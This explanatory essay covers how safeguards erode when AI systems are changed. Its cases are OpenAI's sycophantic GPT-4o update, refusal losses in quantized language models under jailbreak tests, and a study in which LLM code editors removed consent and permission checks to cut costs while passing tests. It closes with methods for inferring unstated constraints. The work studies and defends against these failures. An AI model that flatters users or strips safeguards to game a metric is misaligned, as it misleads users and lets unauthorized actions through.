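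Safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly tested for harm by malicious users. They also included questions on subjects such as suicide and health. Testing whether a model will help a criminal shows little about whether it will encourage a well-meaning person to make a bad decision.

OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. Because people like flattery, this preference couldn't establish that the model was good for them. The test also measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the update had added to training. A model trained to earn such ratings should do well on them, so a good result partly confirmed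 that the training had worked.

An experiment by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in March 2026, shows that users' approval can be misleading. According to a summary on the Korean site Prism Agenda, the experiment tested 2,405 people. After one conversation with a sycophantic model, participants were surer that they were in the right and less willing to apologize, but they trusted that model more and wanted to use it again. In an A/B test that measures preference and return visits, the greater trust and the desire to return would both count as improvements.

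Expert testers, who came closest to catching the problem, talked with the model before release and reported that its behavior felt slightly off. Hands-on testing can reveal a fault that nobody has written a test for, but it doesn't measure how common the fault is. The two sources differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. Both accounts can be true if the discussion never became a formal objection, but the employees' account makes ignorance a less convincing explanation for the release.

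OpenAI's managers released the update because it had done well in automated tests and A/B tests, even though testers were uneasy about it. The company later called this the wrong decision. The software developer Simon Willison thought its biggest mistake was trusting those results over the testers' judgment.

### How well the case fits the definition

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. On a strict reading, the case therefore fails the third test for an implicit constraint, which is that no objective, test or requirement mentions the harm. OpenAI had written down the principle, but its accounts mention no record from before the update that the training recipe had to give the primary signal a certain amount of influence to keep sycophancy down.

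The second test is also hard to apply, because OpenAI deliberately included the primary signal in training but has not explained what it rewards. If it rewards accuracy or general quality, it limited flattery only as a by-product. If its designers built it partly to enforce the Model Spec, it was an explicit safeguard that later changes weakened.

On the first test, the rollback is fair evidence that the update as a whole increased sycophancy, because the behavior became more balanced when the old version returned. To identify which change was responsible, OpenAI would need an ablation, in which engineers retrain the model with one change left out at a time and compare the results. Neither of its accounts includes one, nor does its later report on GPT-5, which also discusses the episode. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that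 internal teams had traced the fault to giving too much weight to exchanges users liked, but this is also the company's own diagnosis, and it has no published data behind it.

Even an ablation might not settle whether the update removed a restraint or added a harmful incentive, because only the relative weights in a weighted sum affect which answer scores highest. In the example, the frank answer loses when user ratings have a weight of 0.5, but wins by 0.15 if the weight on the primary signal is doubled. A developer may therefore be able to keep the new signal by also strengthening the primary one, provided someone knows what the primary one was doing.

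Meta researchers have published the kind of weight test missing here, using a different model and signal. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a Llama model, varying only the weight on a prediction of whether users would respond with a heart emoji. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, but their shares of the total fell as the third weight increased.

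| Weight on heart reactions | Helpfulness, share of total | Safety, share of total | Change in heart reactions from users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 30% | Baseline |
| 0.1 | 64% | 27% | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | 54% | 23% | +28% |

Helpfulness scores fell further as the new weight rose, and safety scores fell by a similar amount in both new versions. The new weight conflicted with safety partly because people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has just refused a request, even when the refusal was right. The model's tone became bubblier, and the version with the highest weight began ending conversations unnecessarily, with sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The experiment doesn't confirm OpenAI's diagnosis, because a cheerful tone is not the same as sycophancy. But it is strong evidence for the general mechanism, since the three versions were otherwise trained identically and each answered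 at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

A study of open models also casts doubt on whether sycophancy comes from user preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three model families after each stage of training, using three benchmarks. Before any preference training, the scores were already at least 92% as high as they were afterward. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

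These models learned from prepared pairs of better and worse responses, not from chatbot users' ratings, so the results don't directly contradict OpenAI's explanation and may even support half of it. If a model already tends to flatter before reinforcement learning begins, user ratings don't have to create that tendency, only outweigh whatever was restraining it.

### Changes to OpenAI's launch process

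OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat concerns about model behavior, including deception, reliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a release. It said it would act on testers' judgment even when A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for some releases and said it would announce small updates along with their known limitations.

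In its first account, OpenAI also proposed giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, because the update had relied too much on short-term feedback. This might help with flattery that people tire of after a week. But the withdrawn version had made people more likely to return each day, and participants in the *Science* experiment wanted to come back to the model that flattered them. As with the recommenders discussed earlier, a high return rate doesn't show that people are better off.

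The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a training signal for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The safeguard against sycophancy had depended on other signals, and this gave it its own weight in the reward. DeepSeek's reward for consistent language did the same for that property.

Commercial pressure on that weight continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with people. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

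### Sycophancy in later models

GPT-5 was considerably less sycophantic than GPT-4o on OpenAI's own measures. On a fixed set of conversations, where lower scores are better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, and its reasoning model scored 0.040. In early tests with real users, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

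Since OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on a sycophancy score, some of that gain may be limited to the kinds of sycophancy its graders can recognize. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, calls the improvement large but warns that training against visible flattery could eventually produce flattery that people don't notice. Testing by people who had no part in designing the score would help to check this.

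Evidence from outside OpenAI is less encouraging. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies on about 2,000 Reddit posts in which most commenters had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time. In figures from Anthropic that Willison quoted in May 2026, an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A low average can therefore hide a high rate on subjects where people may be especially open to influence. A Stanford study described in Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* found that nearly half of the known weaknesses of language models had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, but sycophancy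 was one of three that had become worse.

These results don't form a single trend, because the tests measure different things. SycEval challenges a model's correct answers and counts how often the model abandons them, while ELEPHANT tests whether a model excessively protects a user's self-image. Yang and colleagues found that the choice of test can reverse a conclusion about the same model. Between fine-tuning and the final version, SmolLM3's score on SycEval fell from 53% to 43%, while its score for agreeing with users' opinions stayed at 92%. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites research showing that results change substantially when the user's claim is phrased as a question, and warns that many benchmarks rely on automated judges that nobody has compared with human perceptions.

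OpenAI has since added tests for related harms. In October 2025 it introduced an evaluation of emotional reliance, which had not been part of its launch checks that spring. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on the August 2026 update to ChatGPT, gives results for emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm in long simulated conversations, but does not list sycophancy as a separate evaluation. On self-harm, 90.1% of responses from one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, met OpenAI's policy, down from 96.7% for its predecessor. OpenAI released the model after online experiments showed no increase in undesirable responses. As in April 2025, the online results were favorable while another test gave cause for concern, but this time the online experiments checked for the harm itself as well as for signs that users were pleased.

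## Systems made cheaper while their test scores hold

OpenAI updated GPT-4o to make it better, but teams also change systems only to save computing time or money. Ariane's developers, for example, left three variables unprotected partly to save processor time. The objective is then to use less time or money, and the feasible set is every version that still passes the tests. As the theorems about incomplete objectives suggest, removing an untested property improves the objective if that property uses computing time or money, while a property that uses neither may get stronger or weaker. Experiments on compressed models and on programs rewritten by language models give examples of both.

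### Average accuracy and rare cases

A neural network's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Developers compress a network mainly by pruning, which sets some weights to zero, or by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Quantizing from 16 bits to 4 cuts the model to about a quarter of its size, but it rounds the weights heavily, because a 4-bit number can take only 16 values and a 16-bit number can take 65,536.

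Accuracy on a small category can fall sharply with little change in the average score. If a category makes up 1% of a test and accuracy on it falls from 80% to 40%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 percentage points.

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues looked for such losses in image classifiers. At each level of pruning, they trained 30 networks on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. Removing half the weights lowered average accuracy from 76.7% to 75.9%, but 170 categories changed significantly more or less than the average. With 70% of the weights removed, average accuracy was 75.0% and 372 categories did. The statistical test would flag about 50 categories by chance, far fewer than either count. Quantization to 8 bits affected fewer categories than pruning did, 119 or 144 depending on the method.

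Many of the affected images were already hard to classify. Uncompressed networks got only about 40% of them right, and people who examined a sample judged that a fifth had a wrong or inadequate label. For those images, a changed answer isn't clearly a loss.

In a follow-up, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) examined how compression affected different groups of people. They trained networks to tell whether a celebrity in a photograph was blond. Pruning 95% of the weights lowered accuracy from 94.7% to 93.4%. The rate of wrongly labeling people as blond rose by half for men, and doubled for older men, but rose by only 6% for women. Blond men made up less than 1% of the training images. The share of blond people the network missed rose by about 8 percentage points for women and 5 for men. Compression therefore distributed its errors unevenly, but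 which group was affected more depended on the type of error.

The damage also depends on how developers compress a network. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) reports that with careful pruning and extra training, networks with up to 90% of their weights removed may show no added bias.

### Refusals in compressed language models

Chat models on laptops and phones are usually 4-bit copies of the model the developer evaluated. Kaya (2026) notes in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that a third party often makes the copy with a single command and usually checks only that the copy is still capable. The developer may require in writing that the model refuse dangerous requests, but whoever compresses it may have no test for this.

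In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether quality checks catch safety losses in 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, text quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The largest drop was in a small Llama model, which gained 8 points on a quality score while its refusal rate fell by 68 points. AI judges labeled the answers, but all nine findings held with a second judge from another company.

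Other audits found much less harm. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, report that for seven of nine models, attacks succeeded no more often against the 4-bit version than against the original. Clear harm was concentrated in the model that was weakest originally, where the attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36%.

The compression method also affects safety, and the best method for one model can be the worst for another. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) had five linguists rate answers to 1,067 questions from a Llama model and its quantized versions. The linguists judged 7.4% of the original model's answers unsafe, compared with 7.8% after one kind of 4-bit quantization and 13.5% after a 2-bit kind. On a Mistral model,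 the same 4-bit method was the least safe of the three tested at that precision, reducing the share of answers an AI judge rated safe from 85% to 76%.

Companies can also compress a model's working memory, which stores intermediate results for the conversation so far. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested this on 11 models in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026). Mistral-7B lost 15% of its refusals, while its perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, rose by only 3%. Another model's perplexity jumped from about 7 to 1,800 at 6 bits, which any developer would notice. No single precision was safe for every model.

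### Why the audits disagree

Quantization methods often choose rounded weights that keep reconstruction error low, so that the compressed model's calculations stay close to the original's. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) argues that this target gives no signal to preserve safe behavior. Zero error would preserve the model's refusals along with everything else, but any remaining error counts the same whether it changes the wording of a recipe or turns a refusal into an answer. Refusals are especially vulnerable because they depend heavily on the first few tokens of a reply.

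Kaya tested whether rounding itself weakens refusals or whether any change of the same size would weaken them. The compressed model's weights are the original weights plus a rounding error. Kaya built other versions by reversing, halving, doubling or shuffling that error, and some by replacing it with random noise of the same size.

Two of the three small models changed significantly, in opposite directions. When the test supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, the 4-bit Qwen model produced harmful content in 24% of cases, up from 18%. On jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's refusals, the 4-bit Llama model's compliance fell from 45% to 35%. But it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it hadn't become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

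Random errors of the same size raised both models' compliance in some cases and lowered it in others, with an average change near zero. The real rounding error had a consistent effect that grew roughly in proportion to its size. Even half of Llama's error lowered compliance by 6 points but barely changed the usual quality measure. Kaya concludes that the change in compliance depends on the particular rounding error, which would explain why audits of different builds disagree.

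On this evidence, high precision is a poor example of an implicit safety constraint. Losing precision can change refusals substantially, but for these models a random loss of precision did not change how common refusals were on average. High precision keeps a model close to the version somebody tested, and a compressed copy may be better or worse. However, Kaya's sample is small, and the much larger losses in Kadadekar's audit may have other causes.

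Counting changed answers can exaggerate how much safety a model loses when it is compressed. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites research in which quantization flipped 5–13.6% of answers between right and wrong while accuracy fell by less than 2%. In Kaya's tests, the verdict changed on 3–10% of prompts even for 8-bit copies, but about as many moved toward refusal as away from it. A check for lost safety therefore needs to compare overall refusal rates on the same prompts before and after compression.

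Developers can also design the compression method to preserve safety behavior. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) describes a pruning method that identifies and keeps the parts of a model that matter most for refusing. The method produced refusal rates up to 50% higher than ordinary pruning did with the same amount of computing. Xu and colleagues recovered up to 97% of the lost safety behavior by giving sensitive layers more precision, which used at most 7% more memory.

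### Programs that a language model rewrites to save money

Refusing a request takes a model about as much work as answering it, so compression doesn't particularly favor removing refusals. Each permission check, however, adds work. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to such checks when a language model, called the editor, repeatedly rewrites a small program that acts on people's requests. The editor itself doesn't change.

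The programs did four kinds of task:

- **Session access:** return data only if the session still has permission.
- **File writing:** write only inside an authorized folder, even if a link changes where a path leads.
- **Tool approval:** act only within an approval's limits on amount, number of uses and time.
- **User consent:** act only on a simulated user's agreement to that action, which the user can withdraw.

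The editor had to reduce the total service cost. Carrying out an action added one unit, and checking that it was allowed added 10 to 12. The editor's instructions always included the full safety rules and a requirement to preserve them.

The researchers combined the four tasks with three editors (Devstral 2, GLM 4.7 Flash and Qwen3 Coder), two prices for a query that shows whether anything has changed, and 12 random seeds, which gave 4 × 3 × 2 × 12 = 288 matched blocks. In each block, they ran eight versions of the process for 12 generations, all starting from the same correct program, called the founder.

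In each generation, the editor proposed two new programs. When the aim was to save money, the old program and both proposals were tested, and the cheapest one that passed became the current program. If all three failed, the ordinary rule kept the old program. For the first three generations, the tests covered basic requests, repeated requests, denials and changes of scope. From the fourth generation on, they also covered events such as permission updates and unusual orderings. Separate hidden tests measured safety and never affected which program was kept.

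### When the checks disappeared

In one recorded failure, a user consented to an action, the edited program carried it out twice, the user withdrew consent, and two more requests arrived. The founder checks for consent each time. The edited program saved units by checking once and reusing the answer for all four requests, so the last two actions were unauthorized. It used 12 units for the check and 1 for each action, or 16 in total. A later repair made it check at every request. It then carried out two actions and refused two, using 4 × 12 + 2 = 50 units.

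Consent checks were the worst affected. When the editor kept revising the latest program to cut costs, 61 of the 72 consent programs became unsafe within three generations, before the wider tests began. Service costs fell by 71% over the same three generations, and all but one of the failures began in a generation when the cost fell. By generation 12, only 13 of the 61 programs had become safe again.

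The table shows the state of the programs after 12 generations. Each task had 72 programs under each rule.

| Rule | Unsafe, consent | Unsafe, approval | Unsafe, session | Unsafe, files | Fully correct, of 288 | Service cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut costs, edit the latest version | 48 | 14 | 2 | 1 | 193 | 60.9% |
| Cut costs, edit the original | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 269 | 47.9% |
| Improve clarity, edit the latest version | 30 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 244 | 33.1% |
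| Improve clarity, edit the original | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 272 | 24.0% |
| Block unauthorized actions from outside | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 253 | 47.9% |
| Return to an earlier program that passes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 288 | 43.5% |
| Use all the tests from the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 288 | 43.4% |

To count as "fully correct", a program must also complete the work it is allowed to do, so a program can't succeed by refusing everything. The outside guard stopped every unauthorized action, but 35 of the programs behind it still failed in other ways.

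Using all the tests from the start saved 43% and kept every program correct at the end. The least restricted rule saved 61%, but some of that saving came from skipping checks the programs needed. Like the delivery firm's plan D, using all the tests saved less than the largest possible amount but kept harm within the limit.

Programs also became unsafe when the editor was told to make the code clearer, not to reduce costs. In a smaller follow-up, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3 Coder the clarity instructions and ignored cost when choosing among its programs. All six consent programs ended up unsafe, compared with three of six when both the instructions and the choice favored lower cost. A weak editor can evidently break a check just by rewriting it. In the same follow-up, GPT-5.6 Sol cut consent costs by 76% with no unsafe programs in the current tests, so large savings didn't require breaking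 the rules as tested.

### Editing the latest version or the original

The wider tests detected the unsafe programs, but these often kept running because the ordinary rule was to keep the current program if it and both proposals failed. In the follow-up, this happened in all 346 cases where a program was unsafe after the full tests began.

The version the editor started from affected whether it found a repair. The latest version contains both the savings and the mistakes, so an editor starting there has to identify which condition is missing. The founder still has every check, but an editor starting from it has to find the savings again. The latest program stays in use until a better proposal passes, even when the editor works from the founder.

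To isolate this effect, Zhang and colleagues took 42 programs that had already failed and gave the editors the same tests and error reports. After six generations, 14 programs were still unsafe when the editor revised the latest version, compared with one when it revised the founder. Most of the difference came from Qwen3 Coder. GPT-5.6 Sol repaired all 42 from either starting point, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 left one unsafe when editing the latest version and none when editing the founder.

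Starting each edit from the original program helped programs recover from failures, because a bad edit didn't become the basis for the next one. It did not prevent failures, and in the main experiment more than 60 of the 72 consent programs became unsafe at some point under either approach. Developers face a similar choice with the KL penalty, which can use a fixed reference model or one they periodically replace with a newer copy.

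Even the stronger editors needed time to make repairs. When the researchers restored the founder each time all three programs failed, every program that ran during the six generations was correct, whichever editor they used.

### What the controlled setting adds

Rolling back the GPT-4o update couldn't reveal which part of it had caused the flattery. Here the researchers could start several runs from the same program and change only one rule. The simulated environment recorded every unauthorized action, so they could identify the generation in which a safeguard failed. This is strong evidence that the rules for testing and keeping programs determined how long the failures lasted.

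The study is weaker evidence about how often deployed agents lose safeguards, because the researchers built the tasks, chose which safeguards to measure and supplied a correct starting program. They also assumed that their tests judged each action correctly. In a separate trial with airline and retail customer-service agents, they found no sign that cost-cutting weakened safeguards. After a customer withdrew permission, the agents proposed unauthorized changes in 16 of 168 cases before the edits and 14 of 168 after six generations.

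The savings also exclude the cost of testing, which was more than the edits saved if each new program handled only one batch of work. When each program handled 100 batches and all the tests ran from the start, total costs including testing were about 63% of the founder's.

### A safeguard against a rule that did not exist yet

In the main experiment, the written rules covered every check that the editors removed, so those checks were explicit safeguards that the early tests did not cover. Another experiment comes closer to an implicit constraint. Its programs had to pass the full set of tests from the start. After four generations, the researchers added a rule that let a permission depend on another permission further up a chain, or on how sensitive a resource was.

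Some programs had saved money by reusing a permission until its own version number changed. That was safe under the old rules, but under the new ones someone could cancel the permission further up the chain without changing that number, and the program would keep using it. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited, 22 were now unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs were safe but tended to refuse permitted work, and Qwen3 Coder's stayed correct. All 72 founder programs also stayed correct, because they checked the current permission every time. That check had protected against a danger that no test or requirement mentioned, and the edits had removed it to save money.

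An editor could repair these programs quickly once it had the new tests. But some self-improvement systems choose from an archive of earlier programs, ranked by their original scores. Zhang and colleagues tested this with components from two published systems. After 100 edits, selecting by the old scores still produced an unsafe program in 22 of 48 runs, although each of those archives contained a correct one. Rescoring the archives under the new rules removed every failure that the updated tests could detect. On new combinations of events, 3 of the 48 rescored runs were still unsafe after 60 edits, compared with 25 of the runs that kept the old scores.

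## Inferring unstated constraints from how the old system behaved

The repeated permission check in the last experiment mattered only when the researchers added a rule that depended on it. A team about to change a working system doesn't know which of its features will turn out to matter. But it usually has records of how the old system behaved, and researchers have developed several methods for inferring constraints from behavior. Some start from the state in which people have left the world, some from the rewards that skilled people passed up, and others from the properties that held every time a program ran.

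### An intact vase in the middle of a room

Suppose Alice tells a household robot to go to a door and forgets to mention the vase in its path. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) points out that Alice has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact. If she didn't mind breaking it, she probably would have done so by now while taking a shortcut. The robot can therefore infer that it should avoid the vase, even though she never said so.

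Their algorithm needs four inputs: the current state of the room, a model of how actions change it, a list of features that a person might care about (such as the number of broken vases), and a guess at how long Alice has been acting there. It treats her reward as a weighted sum of the features, with unknown weights θ. It also assumes that she chooses almost at random between actions that suit her about equally well, but nearly always takes an action that is much better than the rest. The probability of finding the room in its current state s₀ is then

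p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ),

where the sum covers every past sequence of events τ that ends in s₀. The algorithm looks for the weights that make the current state most probable. The robot then pursues a combination of this inferred reward and its instructions.

In an invented example, Alice has crossed the room ten times, and one of her two equally good routes runs through the vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, the chance that it is still intact is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. If she cares a great deal, the chance is close to 1. But if neither route goes near the vase, it survives whether or not she cares, so its condition is no evidence of what she wants.

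Shah and colleagues compared the algorithm with simpler approaches in small simulated rooms. One penalized any change to the room, and another penalized actions that made other states harder to reach.

| Situation | Instructions only | Penalty for any change | Penalty for lost options | Inference from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the robot's path | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
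| Moving toy train that the robot could step on | Failed | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Apples to harvest, with no instructions | Failed | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| Train that needs a new battery, not mentioned | Failed | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed |

In the second room, the robot penalized for any change immediately broke the train, because a broken train stays in the same place. In the last room, the researchers gave the new algorithm Alice's starting position. No sensible route from there passed the vase, so the algorithm learned nothing about vases and the robot broke one. When the researchers instead specified only that she could have started anywhere, the algorithm accounted for more routes and the robot left the vase intact.

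The 2019 algorithm summed over every possible past, which is feasible only in very small environments. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) instead trained neural networks to simulate backward from the current state. From a single snapshot, a simulated robot learned to balance on its front leg. For running, a simpler rule of staying similar to the snapshots often scored higher. These larger tests also involved only copying skills, so they didn't show whether the method can infer which harms to avoid.

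Lindner and colleagues add that a room may be messy because its owner is too busy to clean it, and that most real environments result from many people acting at once. The method also depends on somebody having listed or learned the right features. If no feature describes broken vases, the robot can't learn to protect them.

Implicit safety constraints are also hard to infer because the algorithm detects only what people have influenced through their choices. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen, which people want in the air but which is there in spite of what they do, so the algorithm would not infer that they want it. A harm that stays low under an implicit constraint is more like the oxygen than the vase. Nobody at Facebook had to work to keep strangers' videos out of a feed that had no good way of searching for them.

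### Rewards that demonstrators passed up

A driver who takes the long way to work every morning probably has a reason. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) describes a procedure for inferring this kind of unstated constraint from behavior. The procedure requires a model of the environment that includes the reward but not the unknown constraints, demonstrations that all obey those constraints, and a list of candidate constraints, each of which bans a single location, action or other feature.

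Given a set of constraints C, the model assigns a path ξ with total reward R(ξ) the probability

P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) ÷ Z(C)

if the path obeys C, and zero otherwise. Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all the permitted paths. A new ban makes Z(C) smaller, so every path that remains becomes more probable. The constraint that best explains the demonstrations is therefore the one that rules out the most probability without ruling out anything the demonstrators did.

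In a small example, a walker on a three-by-three grid starts in the middle of the left column and has to reach the middle of the right column in two moves. The route through the center is 2 units long, while the routes above and below it use diagonal moves and are about 2.83 units long. The reward is the negative of the route's length.

| Route | Reward | Expected with no ban | Expected with the center banned | Seen in 10 demonstrations |
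|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the center | −2.83 | 23.3% | 50% | 6 |
| Through the center | −2 | 53.4% | 0% | 0 |
| Below the center | −2.83 | 23.3% | 50% | 4 |

Banning the center makes each demonstration about 2.1 times as probable (1 ÷ (1 − 0.534)), and all ten together about 2,000 times as probable.

Real problems may involve several constraints, and checking every combination takes too long. Scobee and Sastry therefore add them one at a time:

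1. Work out what share of the expected paths would violate each candidate.
2. Discard any candidate that a demonstration violates.
3. Add the remaining candidate that rules out the largest share.
4. Recalculate and repeat, until another constraint would barely bring the model closer to the demonstrations.

This greedy procedure always rules out at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size would. Without the stopping rule in step 4, the best-fitting answer would be to ban everything that nobody happened to do. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another way to prevent this, a penalty on the size of the constraint set.

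Scobee and Sastry tested the procedure on a simulated 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations. It found several true constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, which walkers would rarely have done anyway because the goal was to the right. They also learned a reward from people crossing a floor without an obstacle, then recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the same floor. The procedure detected the obstacle but also flagged three squares that were not part of it.

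A team could use the same procedure before a change, with the new system as the model and the old system's records as the demonstrations. For the delivery firm with the new vans, the model would predict plan E, which uses the motorway both ways with longer shifts, but the records would contain only plan C. The procedure would infer a ban on motorways because that rules out both D and E, whereas a ban on longer shifts rules out only E. This warning is useful because it identifies the old limit that the new software would benefit most from crossing. But it would apply equally to the harmless plan D and the dangerous plan E, and the firm would still need crash data to tell them apart.

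### Learning constraints without unsafe examples

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extended this approach to tasks with too many states to list, using a neural network to represent the constraints. Many later methods learn by trial and error or from records that include violations, and either can be dangerous when the constraint concerns safety.

*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) describes a method that infers constraints from safe demonstrations alone. The method first uses the demonstrations to learn a model of how the system responds to actions. Within that model, it makes small random changes to the demonstrator's actions and keeps the variations that would have earned more reward. If the demonstrator was already doing as well as the constraints allowed, any variation that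 does better must violate a constraint, so the method gets examples of unsafe behavior without anyone having to carry it out.

In four simulated mazes, the areas the method marked as unsafe overlapped with the real ones by 0.71 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.43 for the main earlier method. In five simulated robot tasks, robots trained with its constraints violated the real ones 35–97% less often. These are good results for a method that had less data than competing methods, but they depend on knowing the reward and on demonstrators who are close to optimal. In a simpler test, the researchers specified the form of the constraint and used the method to locate a boundary at −3. It put the boundary at −2.98 in one task but at −2.05 in another, where the demonstrations were further from optimal.

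Other recent work relaxes different assumptions. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) balances caution against high-reward behavior that may include unsafe steps. *ILCL* (2025) learns constraints on the order of events, which would include asking for consent before acting, and tests them in environments the demonstrators never saw.

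The most important recent finding for anyone planning to change a system is that, under ideal conditions, the constraint these methods learn covers every state from which failure is inevitable. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves this and illustrates it with a driver crossing a forest. A good driver never hits a tree, but also never gets into a position where hitting one is inevitable, such as heading for it too fast to turn. The demonstrations contain neither situation, so a learner can't separate them. In a simulation with about 200 driving tasks, the learned constraint came close to covering every state from which a crash was inevitable.

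That set is larger for a sluggish car than for an agile one, so a constraint learned from the sluggish car restricts the agile one more than necessary and may leave it with no permitted way to finish a task. A constraint recovered from an old system partly reflects that system's abilities, which the planned change will often alter. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning constraints from several systems with different abilities and ruling out only the states that all of those constraints forbid.

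### Properties that held in every run

Software engineers can find a program's unstated constraints without knowing what anyone intended. An invariant is a property that always holds at some point in a program. Programmers rarely write invariants down, so someone who edits the code can break one and cause a fault in a distant part of the program. Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues (2001), in *Dynamically discovering likely program invariants to support program evolution*, built a tool called Daikon to find invariants. In a C program with no written invariants, it found some that helped with modifying it.

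*The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) describes a later version. Daikon adds instructions to a program so that the program outputs the values of its variables, then runs it on a set of inputs. It checks 75 kinds of property, such as "x is never zero", "x stays between a and b" and "x is less than y", and drops each one as soon as an observation contradicts it. It also removes properties that follow from others and those that could easily have held by chance. It outputs a list of likely invariants, which a programmer can add to the code as checks that fail if a later change breaks them.

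One example is a stack, a list in which programs add and remove items at the same end. Daikon reported that the position of the top item always stayed within the space reserved for the list, which the stack needs to work properly. It also reported that no item on the stack was ever empty, which the stack didn't require and which was true only because the tests never added an empty item. Both properties held in every run, so someone who understood stacks had to determine which one the stack required.

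A tool like this could have inferred from Ariane 4 flight records that the horizontal bias stayed below a limit well within the range of a 16-bit integer, without any information about why it stayed small. The project would still have had to simulate the Ariane 5 trajectory before launch to see the value exceed that limit.

Rare failures are harder to catch because a property that fails once in 1,000 runs has about a 37% chance of holding throughout 1,000 runs, and would then look like an invariant. Proof can help, and in tests on Java programs, a separate checker proved over 95% of the properties that Daikon reported. But proving that a property always holds in the old program doesn't show that breaking it in a new program would cause harm.

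### The logs of a follow-based feed

Suppose an engineer had run Daikon on the logs of a feed made up of posts and reshares from followed accounts. Daikon can read spreadsheets as well as program traces, so the engineer could give it one row for each day and one for each post. The daily rows matter because Daikon drops a property after a single exception. "No impression comes from a stranger" would fail the first time someone reshared a stranger's post, but "strangers' posts make up less than 5% of impressions" could hold every day for years.

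The table shows some properties that such logs might contain. The figures are invented.

| Property that always held | Change that breaks it |
|---|---|
| Strangers' posts make up less than 5% of a day's impressions | Recommending strangers' posts |
| No post reaches thousands of people beyond its author's followers unless someone shares it | Recommending strangers' posts |
| No video lasts longer than 60 seconds | Raising the limit on length |
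| No post has more than 10 photographs | Adding albums |
| Fewer posts appear at 4 a.m. than at noon, by the company's clock | Gaining users in other time zones |
| Users type more comments than they dictate | Improving speech recognition |

The first two properties correspond to effects of the follow graph that may have limited harm. A tool could have flagged both on the first day of a trial, without any theory of social media. It would also have flagged the other four, though few people would consider those changes dangerous. With 40 logged quantities there are 780 pairs to compare, so a real list could be very long, and a major redesign might break hundreds of entries.

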